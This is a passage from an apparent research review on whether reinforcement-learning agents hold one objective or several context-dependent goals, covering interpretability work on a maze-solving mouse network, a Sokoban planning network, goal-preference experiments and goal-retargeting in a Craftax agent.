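The team had some evidence that the cheese goal consists of several smaller circuits, each with its own trigger. Different channels that record the position of the cheese seemed to set off the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. But the team observed this by inspecting individual mazes, and did not yet know how the rest of the network uses these channels.

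The edits are evidence against the idea that the mouse neglects distant cheese because the network fails to recognise it. When the researchers put a clear record of cheese into the middle of the network, the mouse still tended to ignore it if it was far from the route to the corner. The later layers must therefore be at least partly responsible for reducing the influence of such cheese. They could be applying a context-dependent weight, discounting for distance, or estimating the path poorly.

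### Edits that work in one direction only

Mini and colleagues also changed all 32,768 activations at once. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and again without it, both times with the mouse at the start, and took the difference:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse substantially less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding the vector did not make it more likely to do so.

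The result is better explained if the vector represents the presence of cheese at a particular location than if it represents how much the mouse wants cheese. Subtracting the vector would then hide the cheese from the network, while adding it would change little because the network already represents the cheese. If the vector represented how much the mouse wants cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly. Two other observations support the location explanation. Subtracting the vector often had exactly the same effect on the mouse's movements as removing the cheese from the picture. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a general reduction in the value of cheese would have worked wherever the cheese was.

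For the corner, the asymmetry was reversed. The researchers altered a maze so that its open squares reached farther up into the top-right corner, and calculated the difference between the activations for the altered maze and the original. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of reaching the corner and that the vector raises this priority. The vector could equally represent the existence of a path to the corner, since this is how the two mazes differ. Neither account explains well why subtraction has no effect.

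When the researchers added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right. They were surprised that the two edits did not interfere with each other. The result suggests that the network handles the cheese and the corner somewhat separately, as shard theory predicts. But a single objective with two fixed terms would also fit the result, and none of these experiments measured whether an edit has the same effect on trade-offs in different mazes.

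### How far the influence of the cheese reaches

A later experiment on the same network tested whether cheese affects the mouse only when the cheese is nearby. The experimenter removed all the inner walls from a 15×15 maze and recorded which way the network would send the mouse from every square. With no cheese, the mouse headed clearly for the top-right corner only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle of the maze, its direction seemed arbitrary. The experimenter then put cheese in each of the four corners in turn and near the centre. Each time, the mouse's direction changed markedly close to the cheese and hardly at all farther away.

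Probes showed that the network still encodes the presence of cheese that has no visible effect on the mouse. A probe could tell whether there was cheese in the maze almost perfectly from most layers, and with 90 per cent accuracy from the final layer, which produces the action probabilities. In the layer where Mini and colleagues found the 11 channels, a single activation was enough. The experimenter had expected the later layers to lose information about distant cheese. Distance did strongly affect how much the cheese changed the activations in those layers. Removing the cheese changed them a great deal when the mouse was next to it, but the change shrank sharply once the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal.

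This pattern looks like a cheese goal that becomes active at close range, which is somewhat hard to produce with a fixed discount. With the values used above, the corner is worth 6 × 0.9¹⁴ = 1.37 to a mouse 14 steps away at the centre of the empty maze, and cheese eight steps away is worth 4.30. Both values are small, but a mouse that always picked the best option would still go to the cheese. The mouse would appear indifferent only if small differences in value had little effect on the action probabilities.

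The contextual-goals model doesn't fit much better. If distant cheese fails to activate the cheese goal, the corner goal should take over and the mouse should go from the middle of the maze to the corner, but it wandered. The simplest explanation may be that the network was never trained on a maze without walls and has no sensible response to one. The experimenter listed this as a limitation, along with the use of only one network and one maze size.

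The experiment also can't settle whether the network responds to path length or to straight-line distance. Another probe explained 98 per cent of the variation in the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese, but in an empty maze this distance is almost the same as the number of steps. Running the probe in mazes with walls, where the two differ, would show which one the network computes.

### Does the mouse plan at all?

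The study does not show that the mouse has any plans for the two models to describe. Its success in training shows only that the network can usually pick the right turn from a picture of the maze. Mini and colleagues found where the network records the cheese's location, which is a destination rather than a plan for reaching it. They did not look for a representation of the mouse's future moves or check whether changing one would change its route.

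The network's design makes search unlikely. The network passes each picture through its 15 layers once and keeps nothing for the next step, so it would have to generate and compare routes within a single pass. One member of the team thought search was very awkward for such a network to represent, and practically ruled out unless its design changed considerably. On this view, the mouse can still choose actions based on their likely results, but it has no separate procedure that searches for the best route by a fixed criterion.

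Another analysis of the network suggests a simpler mechanism, in which many components each respond to a different pattern in the maze and push for a particular move. Some push towards the cheese and others towards the corner. The last layers add up the pushes, and the mouse moves in whichever direction has the larger total. This resembles the bidding of shards, except that the components push for single moves instead of plans. Since they do not act through a planner, they would count as reflexes rather than goals.

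The corner goal is also imprecise. Left to itself, the mouse often stops short of the corner or settles well below it. Before publishing their results, the team invited predictions about the network and offered three possibilities: a single objective that the network plans for, several goals activated by context, and something stranger than either. One respondent assigned these probabilities of 10, 60 and 30 per cent. The mouse's behaviour in the empty maze and its vague attraction to the top right are reasons to keep the third possibility open.

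### The objection from stronger learners

One critic argued that the network was too weak to show much about more capable agents. The critic expected that describing agents as pursuing one thing would become simpler and more accurate as they improved, and proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment. If DreamerV3 were trained on the same mazes, with the cheese in the same 5×5 block, the critic gave even odds that it would find the cheese in over 90 per cent of the test mazes, and a 20 per cent chance that it would do so in over 99 per cent. The original mouse found it in about 70 per cent.

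A member of the team replied that the network was not weak at its task, since it got the cheese in nearly every training episode and a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer learned to do the same. Another team member had trained new networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour, a modest replication. The member who replied expected DreamerV3 to learn faster but still to miss the cheese sometimes, and would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90 per cent and very surprised by one above 99. The exchange ended without an experiment to test these predictions.

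The two sides agreed more about the training mazes. The critic suggested keeping 25 possible squares for the cheese but scattering them across the maze, and the team member thought this had a good chance of producing something closer to a mouse that seeks cheese everywhere. Results from the existing networks are consistent with this, since those trained with the cheese in larger blocks find it more often, as Ruthenis's selection argument predicts. In the 5×5 training mazes, an attraction to the top right helped the mouse or barely hindered it, so training did not select against it. Once the cheese could be far from the corner, the attraction began to reduce the mouse's reward, but it did not disappear completely. Even when the cheese could be anywhere in a 15×15 block, which covers the whole of many mazes, the trained mouse occasionally ignored the cheese and went up and to the right.

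If a DreamerV3 mouse always went to the cheese, its behaviour would fit both a single objective and a cheese goal that every maze activates and that outweighs the mouse's other goals. It wouldn't show that the mouse plans either. DreamerV3 uses its model of the environment in training, but when the trained agent acts, its policy takes the model's current state and outputs an action without searching through possible futures. To learn whether an agent ranks its goals on a single scale, researchers need to measure how much of one thing it gives up for another. This requires an agent that has earned reward from several things and still has a reason to want each of them.

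## Does a planner contain one objective? The Sokoban network

The maze-solving mouse may not plan, so it can't show how a planning agent would rank its plans. A small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is a better case. Researchers have found plans in its activations, edited them, and traced much of the mechanism that builds them. One team claims that the network is a mesa-optimiser, with a value function that differs from the training reward.

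### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level impossible to finish. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8×8 squares. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, earns 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 with every step. A 30-step solution therefore earns 14 − 3 = 11 points.

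Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network's design, the DRC, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The most closely studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It slides small filters, or kernels, over a grid that matches the level, as the mouse's network does, but it also has a memory. It keeps its activations from one step to the next, so it can continue a calculation it has already begun.

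The designers gave the network neither a planning algorithm nor a model of the game. They argued that it had learned to plan anyway, because it coped with new layouts, learned from relatively little data and solved more levels when given extra time before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI later trained and released their own copy, which has 1.29 million parameters. It solves 99.3 per cent of new levels of the kind it trained on, 76.6 per cent of medium-difficulty levels and 42.8 per cent of hard ones.

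### Finding the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a DRC(3,3) network's activations at each square of the grid. The probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. They did far better than similar probes given only the picture of the level. Across the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

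To test whether the network uses these routes, the researchers built 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then edited the activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to make the first square of the long route point along it. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent then solved 90 to 99 per cent of the walking levels and 56 to 81 per cent of the pushing levels by the long route. Random edits of similar size succeeded in no more than about a third of the levels of either kind.

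These were specially designed levels with an obvious alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on ordinary hard levels, where the agent has to look much further ahead. Their probe correctly predicted over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. When they edited the network to make it push a box in a particular wrong direction, it did so in 49.3 per cent of cases. At least one of the three wrong directions worked in 82.5 per cent of cases. Many of the failed edits would have left a box stuck.

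The agent also tended to recover from such edits. In a nearly empty level, the researchers steered a box along a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped, the agent abandoned the route and took a shorter one to the target. An agent carrying out a stored sequence of moves would not be expected to do this, so the recovery suggests that the network still had an aim after the researchers had overwritten its plan. This evidence is limited because the researchers edited only a few squares at a time, and parts of the old plan may have survived elsewhere and taken over again.

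A network doesn't need memory to have a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network without memory on the same levels as the DRC, and a probe predicted its future box movements almost as well as the DRC's. Its plan formed from layer to layer within a single pass and did not improve from one step to the next. The mouse network's lack of memory is therefore a weaker argument against planning than against search. But the network without memory solved only 26.2 per cent of the hard levels, despite having more than twice as many parameters as the DRC.

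### Why extra time helps

Researchers can give the DRC extra time by showing it the first picture of a level repeatedly without letting it move. Six of these "thinking steps" raise its success rate on medium levels from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent. During these steps, the plan that the probe reads grows longer and predicts the agent's actions more accurately. The agent solves some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the agent pushes its first box onto a target about four steps too early on these levels, and often blocks the way for another box.

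Bush and colleagues examined their network after every million steps of its early training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra time only when the probes could decode its plans well. This makes it more likely that the network uses the extra time to plan rather than for some unrelated calculation.

The agent also sometimes gives itself more time to think by walking in a circle before touching any box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six thinking steps, about 75 per cent of the circles in the first five moves disappeared. They also trained versions that lost fewer points for standing still than for moving. These versions stood still more and circled less, but the total time they spent on both hardly changed.

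Training therefore seems to have favoured circling because it gives the network time to improve its plan. This doesn't show that the network weighs what it loses by waiting against what it gains. A probe for whether the agent was currently circling did only slightly better than a constant guess, so there is little sign that the network even represents that it is circling. It may just have learned to keep away from the boxes until its plan settles.

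The agent's haste on difficult levels is equally hard to interpret. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post by the FAR.AI researchers, suggests that haste may be a reasonable response to the penalty for each step. A rough calculation supports this for the training levels. An agent that places three boxes, gets stuck and reaches the 120-step limit scores 3 − 12 = −9 points, which is 20 points less than a 30-step solution would score. On levels like those in training, six thinking steps raise the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points, which adds 0.08 points on average, while the step penalty deducts 0.6. On the medium levels, they raise the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, which adds about 0.94 points, so waiting would raise the average score.

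The calculation leaves out discounting and the circling that waiting would replace, but it shows how a habit that earned reward on easy levels could look like impatience or poor planning on harder ones. An observer who saw only the levels the agent ruined couldn't tell which of these belongs in its objective.

### How the network builds a plan

A probe can detect a plan without showing where it comes from. To find the source, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues reverse-engineered the FAR.AI network in *Interpreting learned search* (2025), revised in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

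The network's memory includes 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the level. The researchers inspected all of them and classified 59 as path channels, which hold future moves. For example, a strong activation at some square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it to the right. The other 37 either record information such as the next move and the positions of the targets or have no clear meaning.

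The network begins a plan by marking short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets. Its kernels then extend these pieces one square at a time, forward from each box and backward from each target, straight on or round a corner. When a piece from a box meets one from a target, the network has a complete route for that box.

Some pieces of path run into a wall. The network puts a negative activation there, and the same kernels that extended the path carry this activation back along it, which weakens the path. In one large level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight up, because the kernels extend straight lines more strongly than turns. It turned at a wall and then hit another. The negative activation travelled back until the upward path had weakened enough for a different one to grow from the junction and connect with the box. When the researchers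 forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network's route went straight through it.

They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when a path had just weakened sharply next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the weakening in 85 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 49 per cent in the channels for near-future moves. The researchers suggest that negative activations have other uses in the near-future channels, such as choosing between paths.

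If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other and only the stronger one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, one route normally soon disappeared from the network's activations, but removing the connections between the competing channels preserved both. The competition applies only to moves in the near future. The network keeps later moves in separate channels, so it can plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square.

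To check that the path channels store the plan, the researchers erased the information these channels had retained from earlier steps, but left them able to respond to a recent picture of the level. This lowered the success rate on medium levels by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this difference, since doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3 per cent.

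The mechanism is probably not an accident of one training run. Four networks that the team trained separately developed similar path channels and kernels, and most of them showed a clear pattern of competition between directions. In the main network, this pattern appeared within the first 1 per cent of training. But the account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes makes it choose a worse route.

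### Has anyone found a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work establishes that "agentic mesa-optimizers exist". They point to the network's planning process and to what they regard as a learned value function. On their account, the activation along a path represents both the path and how good it is. Targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative. The kernels carry both along the path, and the network generally chooses the path with the stronger activation.

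This is a much more confident conclusion than the team reached in 2024, when Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. Using a probe on the network's activations, they could almost perfectly predict the output of its critic, the part that estimates future reward. But that estimate depends almost entirely on how many steps remain, so the probe may only have been counting the squares on the agent's planned route. When they applied the probe to one square at a time, it was less accurate and its readings did not match the values of different plans.

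They had also found no correlation between the thinking time a level required and the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, examines before solving it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search among alternative plans.

A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box* raised a similar doubt. Extra time might help the network only by allowing more complicated processing of the picture, as extra layers would. The network would then not be searching, and so would not be a mesa-optimiser. The later work largely answers this doubt. It shows that the network holds two routes at once and suppresses one of them, which the 2024 study had looked for without success. It also shows that the network uses the time to extend some paths and weaken others.

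The network's criterion for choosing between paths is less clearly an objective. Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimiser to have an explicitly represented objective, while the 2025 paper describes one more loosely as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The Sokoban network easily meets the looser description, but it is doubtful whether it meets the stricter one, because the strength of a path depends only partly on where it leads. A path that reaches a target gains activation and one that hits a wall loses it, but straight paths also gain more than winding ones. In the level with two equally good routes, the network chose "down" over "right" because its kernels reinforce "down" more strongly.

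The network also makes this comparison locally, between directions at a single square, and it plans for each box separately. Nobody has found a component that scores a complete solution for all four boxes. One might exist among the channels that the researchers could not interpret, but one of the agent's failures suggests that it doesn't. In a level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the agent tries endlessly to put two boxes on the same target. Each half of this plan makes sense for one box, but a criterion for whole plans should rule out the combination, since only one box fits on a target.

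The Sokoban network is good evidence that training can produce a planner that generates alternatives and chooses between them. It is weaker evidence for the single-objective model, because its planning looks more like many small comparisons that together usually produce a good solution.

### Short paths without a stored cost

The agent loses reward with every step, and it usually takes the shorter of two routes. The network's kernels extend all paths at about the same speed, so a short path usually connects its box to a target first and then suppresses competing paths before they are complete. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network does not subtract anything from a plan's score for each step, and that activation along a path contains no record of the path's length.

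The researchers tested this explanation in a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 7 squares long and the other 13. They started the network with all but two squares of each route already in its memory. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one, which arrived with more activation because the network's kernels favour straight lines. When the researchers left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, the network chose the short one.

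The long route takes six more pushes, which lowers the training reward by 0.6 points. A planner that ranked routes by that reward would have rejected it both times. But the result comes from one level and an unnatural starting state, in which the researchers had written the two routes into the network's memory. If the network normally records route length somewhere outside the path channels, that record may have been missing. The test is convincing mainly because its result matches what the kernels were already known to do.

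Breadth-first search can have the same kind of preference. It checks every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches its destination. This order guarantees that it finds a shortest route without scoring any routes. If someone gave it a head start along a long route, it could return that route instead. In both cases, the preference for short routes comes from how the planner works, not from a criterion for scoring finished plans.

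This makes it harder to say what the Sokoban agent's objective is. An observer who inferred it from the agent's play on ordinary levels would include a penalty for each step, and would predict most of the agent's choices correctly. Someone who looked inside the network for this penalty, hoping to raise or lower it, would not find it. They could change how fast paths grow, but this would also affect which routes the network can find. Carlsmith expects values and skills to be entangled like this in messy agents, and in this network the entanglement is visible in particular kernels.

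The same problem arises on very large levels. Activation fades as a path grows, so the plan often fails to extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. This looks like discounting, as if the agent cared less about distant targets. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels of up to 25×25 squares, where the original had failed above 15×15. It is simpler to say that the edit let the network plan farther than that it made the agent more patient. With a factor of 1.4, a plan on an even larger level became stuck in a loop.

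Neither model predicts the agent's choice of the long route. A fixed criterion should rank the two routes the same way whatever half-finished plan is already in memory. A change of goal doesn't explain the choice either, because both routes took the same box to the same target.

A defender of the single objective can reasonably reply that the network's objective is just to get boxes onto targets. Both routes do this equally well, and the planner returns whichever it completes first. This preserves a single objective, but one that differs from the training reward, which also favoured shorter routes. The researchers call the difference benign, and in ordinary levels it is, because the route that connects first is usually the shorter one. When the longer route connects first, someone who expected the agent to follow the training reward would predict the wrong route.

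### One game with one aim

Even a complete account of the network could not settle whether a planner would have one objective or several, because training rewarded only putting four boxes on four targets in every Sokoban level. An agent with contextual goals that had learned only one goal would be indistinguishable from an agent with a single objective. The four boxes don't count as four goals here, because they are interchangeable and the agent has to deliver all of them.

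The mechanism suggests that a second goal could enter at the step where the network marks the targets and begins to grow paths from them. From the researchers' description, the aim of reaching a target seems to come mostly from this step. The kernels that extend these paths could also extend paths that began somewhere else. In this respect they resemble the neutral tool that Ruthenis's critic imagined.

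Suppose a similar network learned a game with red and blue targets, where the floor colour determined which kind it pursued. It could begin strong paths at red targets on one floor and at blue targets on the other, then use the same kernels to extend, prune and choose between them. Disabling those kernels would ruin the agent's plans on both floors, even though its goals depended on the context. Evidence that an agent uses one planner in every situation therefore doesn't show that it has only one objective.

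FAR.AI's Sokoban research grew out of a smaller study of a maze-solving network, *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*. That network can connect any two points in a maze, which makes it "technically a learned optimizer", but the post concludes that its range of goals is too limited to be much use for studying more capable mesa-optimisers. The Sokoban network plans far better but has a similar limitation. In the imaginary game with two kinds of target, an experimenter could change only the floor and measure whether the paths from red and blue targets began with different strengths. This test can't be run on the existing network, because it has only ever planned for one kind of target.

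## Are several learned goals ranked on one scale? Two experiments

The Sokoban network can't show how an agent with several goals chooses between them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and measured which shapes each agent preferred. The agents ranked the shapes fairly consistently, but the experiment tested only their choices. Thomas Bush looked for goals inside an agent that had learned many tasks in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. He edited the agent's weights so that it pursued goals he had chosen, but he suspects that this changed its reflexes rather than what it plans for.

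### Choosing between two objects

Brown and Young's agents are networks with 4.8 million parameters and no memory. They learned in random mazes of 8×8 squares, each with one goal object, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The 12 possible goals came in three colours and four shapes. Some agents trained with only one goal, while others then trained with a second. For some agents, the training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

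The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either, in 100 episodes. They used all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes. Many of the agents had never seen two objects together, and training had not taught them how to choose.

To find out whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

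P(A over B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal. Suppose an agent's scores are 2 for a red cross, 1 for a blue cross and 0 for a black ring. It should choose the red cross over the blue cross 73 per cent of the time, since σ(1) = 0.73, and the blue cross over the black ring equally often. It should choose the red cross over the black ring 88 per cent of the time, since σ(2) = 0.88. If it usually chose the ring over the red cross, its preferences would be circular and no set of scores could describe them.

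Chess players' Elo ratings work the same way. Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, where the agent's preference was smaller than 10 percentage points, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. The predicted choice frequencies were wrong by about nine percentage points on average.

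The test may be easier than it sounds, because the agents typically didn't pursue most of the objects, so many pairs probably combined an object the agent sought with one it ignored. The consistency of the choices is still notable, because nothing in training required it.

### Old goals persist and block new ones

An agent that learned to pursue a blue diamond and then a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds after the second stage of training. Averages over all the two-stage agents trained without distractors show the same pattern. This fits the earlier point that training weakens a goal only if the goal reduces reward in situations the agent visits. The old object was never present in the second stage of these agents' training, so the attraction to it didn't reduce their reward.

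When the two goals shared a colour or shape, the earlier goal also affected how the agent learned the later one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Its attraction to red objects already took it to the new goal, so training put little pressure on it to learn the shape. In some of these cases, the agent's performance didn't drop at all when the goal changed.

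The order of the goals mattered for the same reason. Agents often valued crosses much less if the cross was their second goal than if it was their first, but only when the goals shared a feature. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training alone, with a method they call latent policy gradients. They replace the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulate how training would change them.

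In a simplified version, each number is the value of one colour or shape, and an object's value v is the sum of the two that apply to it. If the object is alone in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability p = σ(v). Each step of simulated training adjusts the numbers in the direction that most quickly increases

J = p + τ · h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards uncertainty, since h is largest when p is one half, and τ determines its weight. The adjustment is proportional to (1 − τv), so the goal's value settles at v = 1/τ, where training has no further effect. The second stage starts from the numbers the first stage produced.

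The table shows an invented example in which 1/τ is 2, every value starts at 0, and all the features are equally easy to learn.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After training on the red diamond, red and diamond each have a value of 1. The red cross therefore starts the second stage with a value of 1 and can gain only 1 more, which red and cross share equally. Cross ends at 0.5, half of what it would have reached without the first stage, while diamond stays at 1. Reversing the stages swaps the values of the two shapes. If the goals have nothing in common, as in the last row, the order makes no difference.

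The second row also implies that the agent would prefer its old goal. The red diamond has a value of 2.5 and the red cross has a value of 2, so the agent would choose the diamond 62 per cent of the time. Psychologists use similar arithmetic to explain why an animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone later played with the light.

The full method adds a matrix that makes some features easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature change the value of another. With the matrix Brown and Young fitted, training on a red cross raises the value of crosses about twice as much as the value of red. The matrix, τ and a starting value together contain 57 numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents.

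The method predicted the preferred object with 87.71 per cent accuracy when the researchers counted "neither object" as a possible outcome, and 79.03 per cent when they considered only the relative preference between the two objects. The lower figure is more relevant to how agents rank their goals, because it excludes predictions of whether an agent reaches either object. Both figures are for agents whose choices the researchers used to fit the 57 numbers, but the method did almost as well on held-out agents. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of two-stage agents much better than guessing.

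A version that used only the last stage of training was less accurate, at 77.28 and 71.69 per cent. But a version that used both stages and ignored their order reached 87.10 and 78.58 per cent, almost as accurate as the full method. Order therefore has a real effect but explains little of the overall variation, and the method may not describe that effect very well.

Brown and Young trained only one agent on most sequences of goals. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and network design, and none was trained for more than two stages. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Scores fitted separately to each object describe the agents' choices better than scores built from features, so this assumption is only approximately true. The researchers did not look for the ten numbers inside the networks. The numbers summarise behaviour, and nothing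 yet shows that they correspond to components that cause it.

### What a common scale leaves open

The consistency of the scores is evidence that these agents compare objects on a common scale. It is also some evidence against one kind of context dependence. If seeing a diamond greatly changed how much an agent valued crosses, a single score for each cross would predict its choices badly.

But every test took place in the same kind of maze. If an agent's scores changed with the colour of the light, its choices could still fit the scoring model perfectly under each colour. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly notes that a single number can represent an animal's drives even if their weights change with context.

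The scores also average over mazes in which the objects were at different distances. They measure how often an agent chooses a cross over a diamond, but not how many extra steps the agent would take to reach the cross, so we can't use them to check whether that trade-off stays the same.

Brown and Young did not look for a planner either. Walls fill only about a fifth of the squares in their mazes, so an agent could often reach an object by moving roughly towards it. A set of reflexes, each pulling towards a colour or shape with a fixed strength, might produce the same scores. The 2023 maze agent may work in a similar way.

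### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

Bush instead wanted to find an agent's goal and change it. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* explains the idea behind this work, called "retargeting the search". An agent that copes with many new problems may have a general-purpose search process, and something in the network must determine what it searches for. If researchers could find that part and change its contents, they could give the agent a new goal without retraining its other abilities.

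In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, Bush describes his study as preliminary. He trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters for 1 billion steps on the game Craftax. The transformer could draw on a record of its past observations. A player has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and earns rewards for a series of achievements. Many tasks depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Bush chose the game because it might encourage an agent to use the same skills for different goals.

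Bush first trained probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would make and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's raw observation. What the agent can see and is carrying often makes it clear what it should do next. Bush then tried to steer the agent by adding the probes' learned directions to its activations, but it did not pursue other goals.

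The evidence doesn't fully support Bush's conclusion that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. When the observation already reveals what the agent will do next, a probe on its activations can't predict this much better, whether or not the agent represents a goal. It would be more informative to test moments when the agent could reasonably mine coal or hunt a cow and the observation doesn't show which it will do. The probes were also linear, so they could miss a goal that the network represents in a more complicated way. Steering also failed, which is some further evidence that the agent has no goal of the kind the probes could find.

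Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, had more success with models that had to infer a hidden goal. They trained the models to predict the actions of agents visiting coloured locations in a particular order, without giving the models the order. In a grid world, a probe could identify the location an agent was heading for, and the probe's confidence increased as the agent's movements provided more evidence.

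The researchers then trained a separate controller for each location, which changed activations in the middle of the model but not its weights. By switching the controllers on in turn, they could make the model visit locations in new orders and complete longer sequences than any it had seen. This looks more like a system that can be given different goals. But the model had learned to imitate agents with many goals, so it had no preference of its own to discover, and the controllers may have supplied part of each goal.

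### Transplanting weights

Bush next looked for goals in the network's weights. He made copies of the trained agent and trained each for another 50 million steps, rewarding only one of 12 tasks: hunting cows, snails, zombies or skeletons; making torches or arrows; gathering coal, iron, stone or wood; and placing stone on water or lava. A penalty discouraged large changes to the weights. Bush then took the weights that had changed most and copied them into the original agent.

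Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent, was enough for the original agent to do as well at the chosen task as the copy that had the extra training. When Bush transplanted weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

Training on different tasks also changed different weights, but the weights for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped substantially, as we would expect of tasks that need similar skills. When Bush repeated the extra training for a task five times in different game worlds, many of the same weights changed most each time, whereas five random selections of weights would have had almost none in common.

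This suggests that Bush found weights that matter for particular tasks in this agent. Another agent might perform the same tasks using very different weights. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned, but the classifiers failed. Bush's five runs were much more likely to agree because they all started from the same trained agent.

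### Reflexes or a planner?

Bush considers two explanations. The transplanted weights might evaluate how good different actions are for a particular goal, or they might strengthen immediate responses, so that an agent with the weights for gathering coal reacts more strongly when it sees coal. He calls the results inconclusive but favours the second explanation, which he compares to "a shard activating when certain conditions apply".

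Each set of weights belongs to a particular task. If the agent had a planner that could pursue any goal, we might find one place, shared across tasks, where its current goal is set. Bush found no such place, and his method gives no obvious way to make the agent pursue a goal for which he has no weights.

The agent can still complete tasks that take several steps, such as making a torch, which requires wood, coal and a crafting table. But a chain of reflexes could do this if each step creates the conditions for the next. Carrying wood might make the agent build a table, and standing beside the table while carrying coal might make it craft a torch. To find out whether the agent plans, an experimenter could block its usual way of getting coal and see whether it finds another. Bush's results do not include such a test, so "reflex" is only a plausible reading of them.

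Extra training may also have created the goals instead of revealing ones that the agent already had. In ordinary Craftax, the agent earns a reward for its first success at most of these tasks. It already knows how to kill a cow, so a small change that makes cows more important to it might be enough to make it kill them whenever it can, even if it previously had no goal of doing so. The small number of changed weights doesn't show that the agent already had the goals, because Bush's penalty on changing weights pushes training towards small changes.

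A researcher could run two further experiments. The first is to train a copy of the agent to do something arbitrary that ordinary play neither rewards nor makes useful, such as standing beside a particular tree. If that behaviour could also be transplanted with only a few hundred weights, the size of the transplant would tell us little about the agent's original goals. The second is to disable the original agent's cow-hunting weights. If it then stopped hunting cows but moved, fought and gathered wood as well as before, this would be better evidence that those weights already served a separate goal.

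### Several needs in one reward

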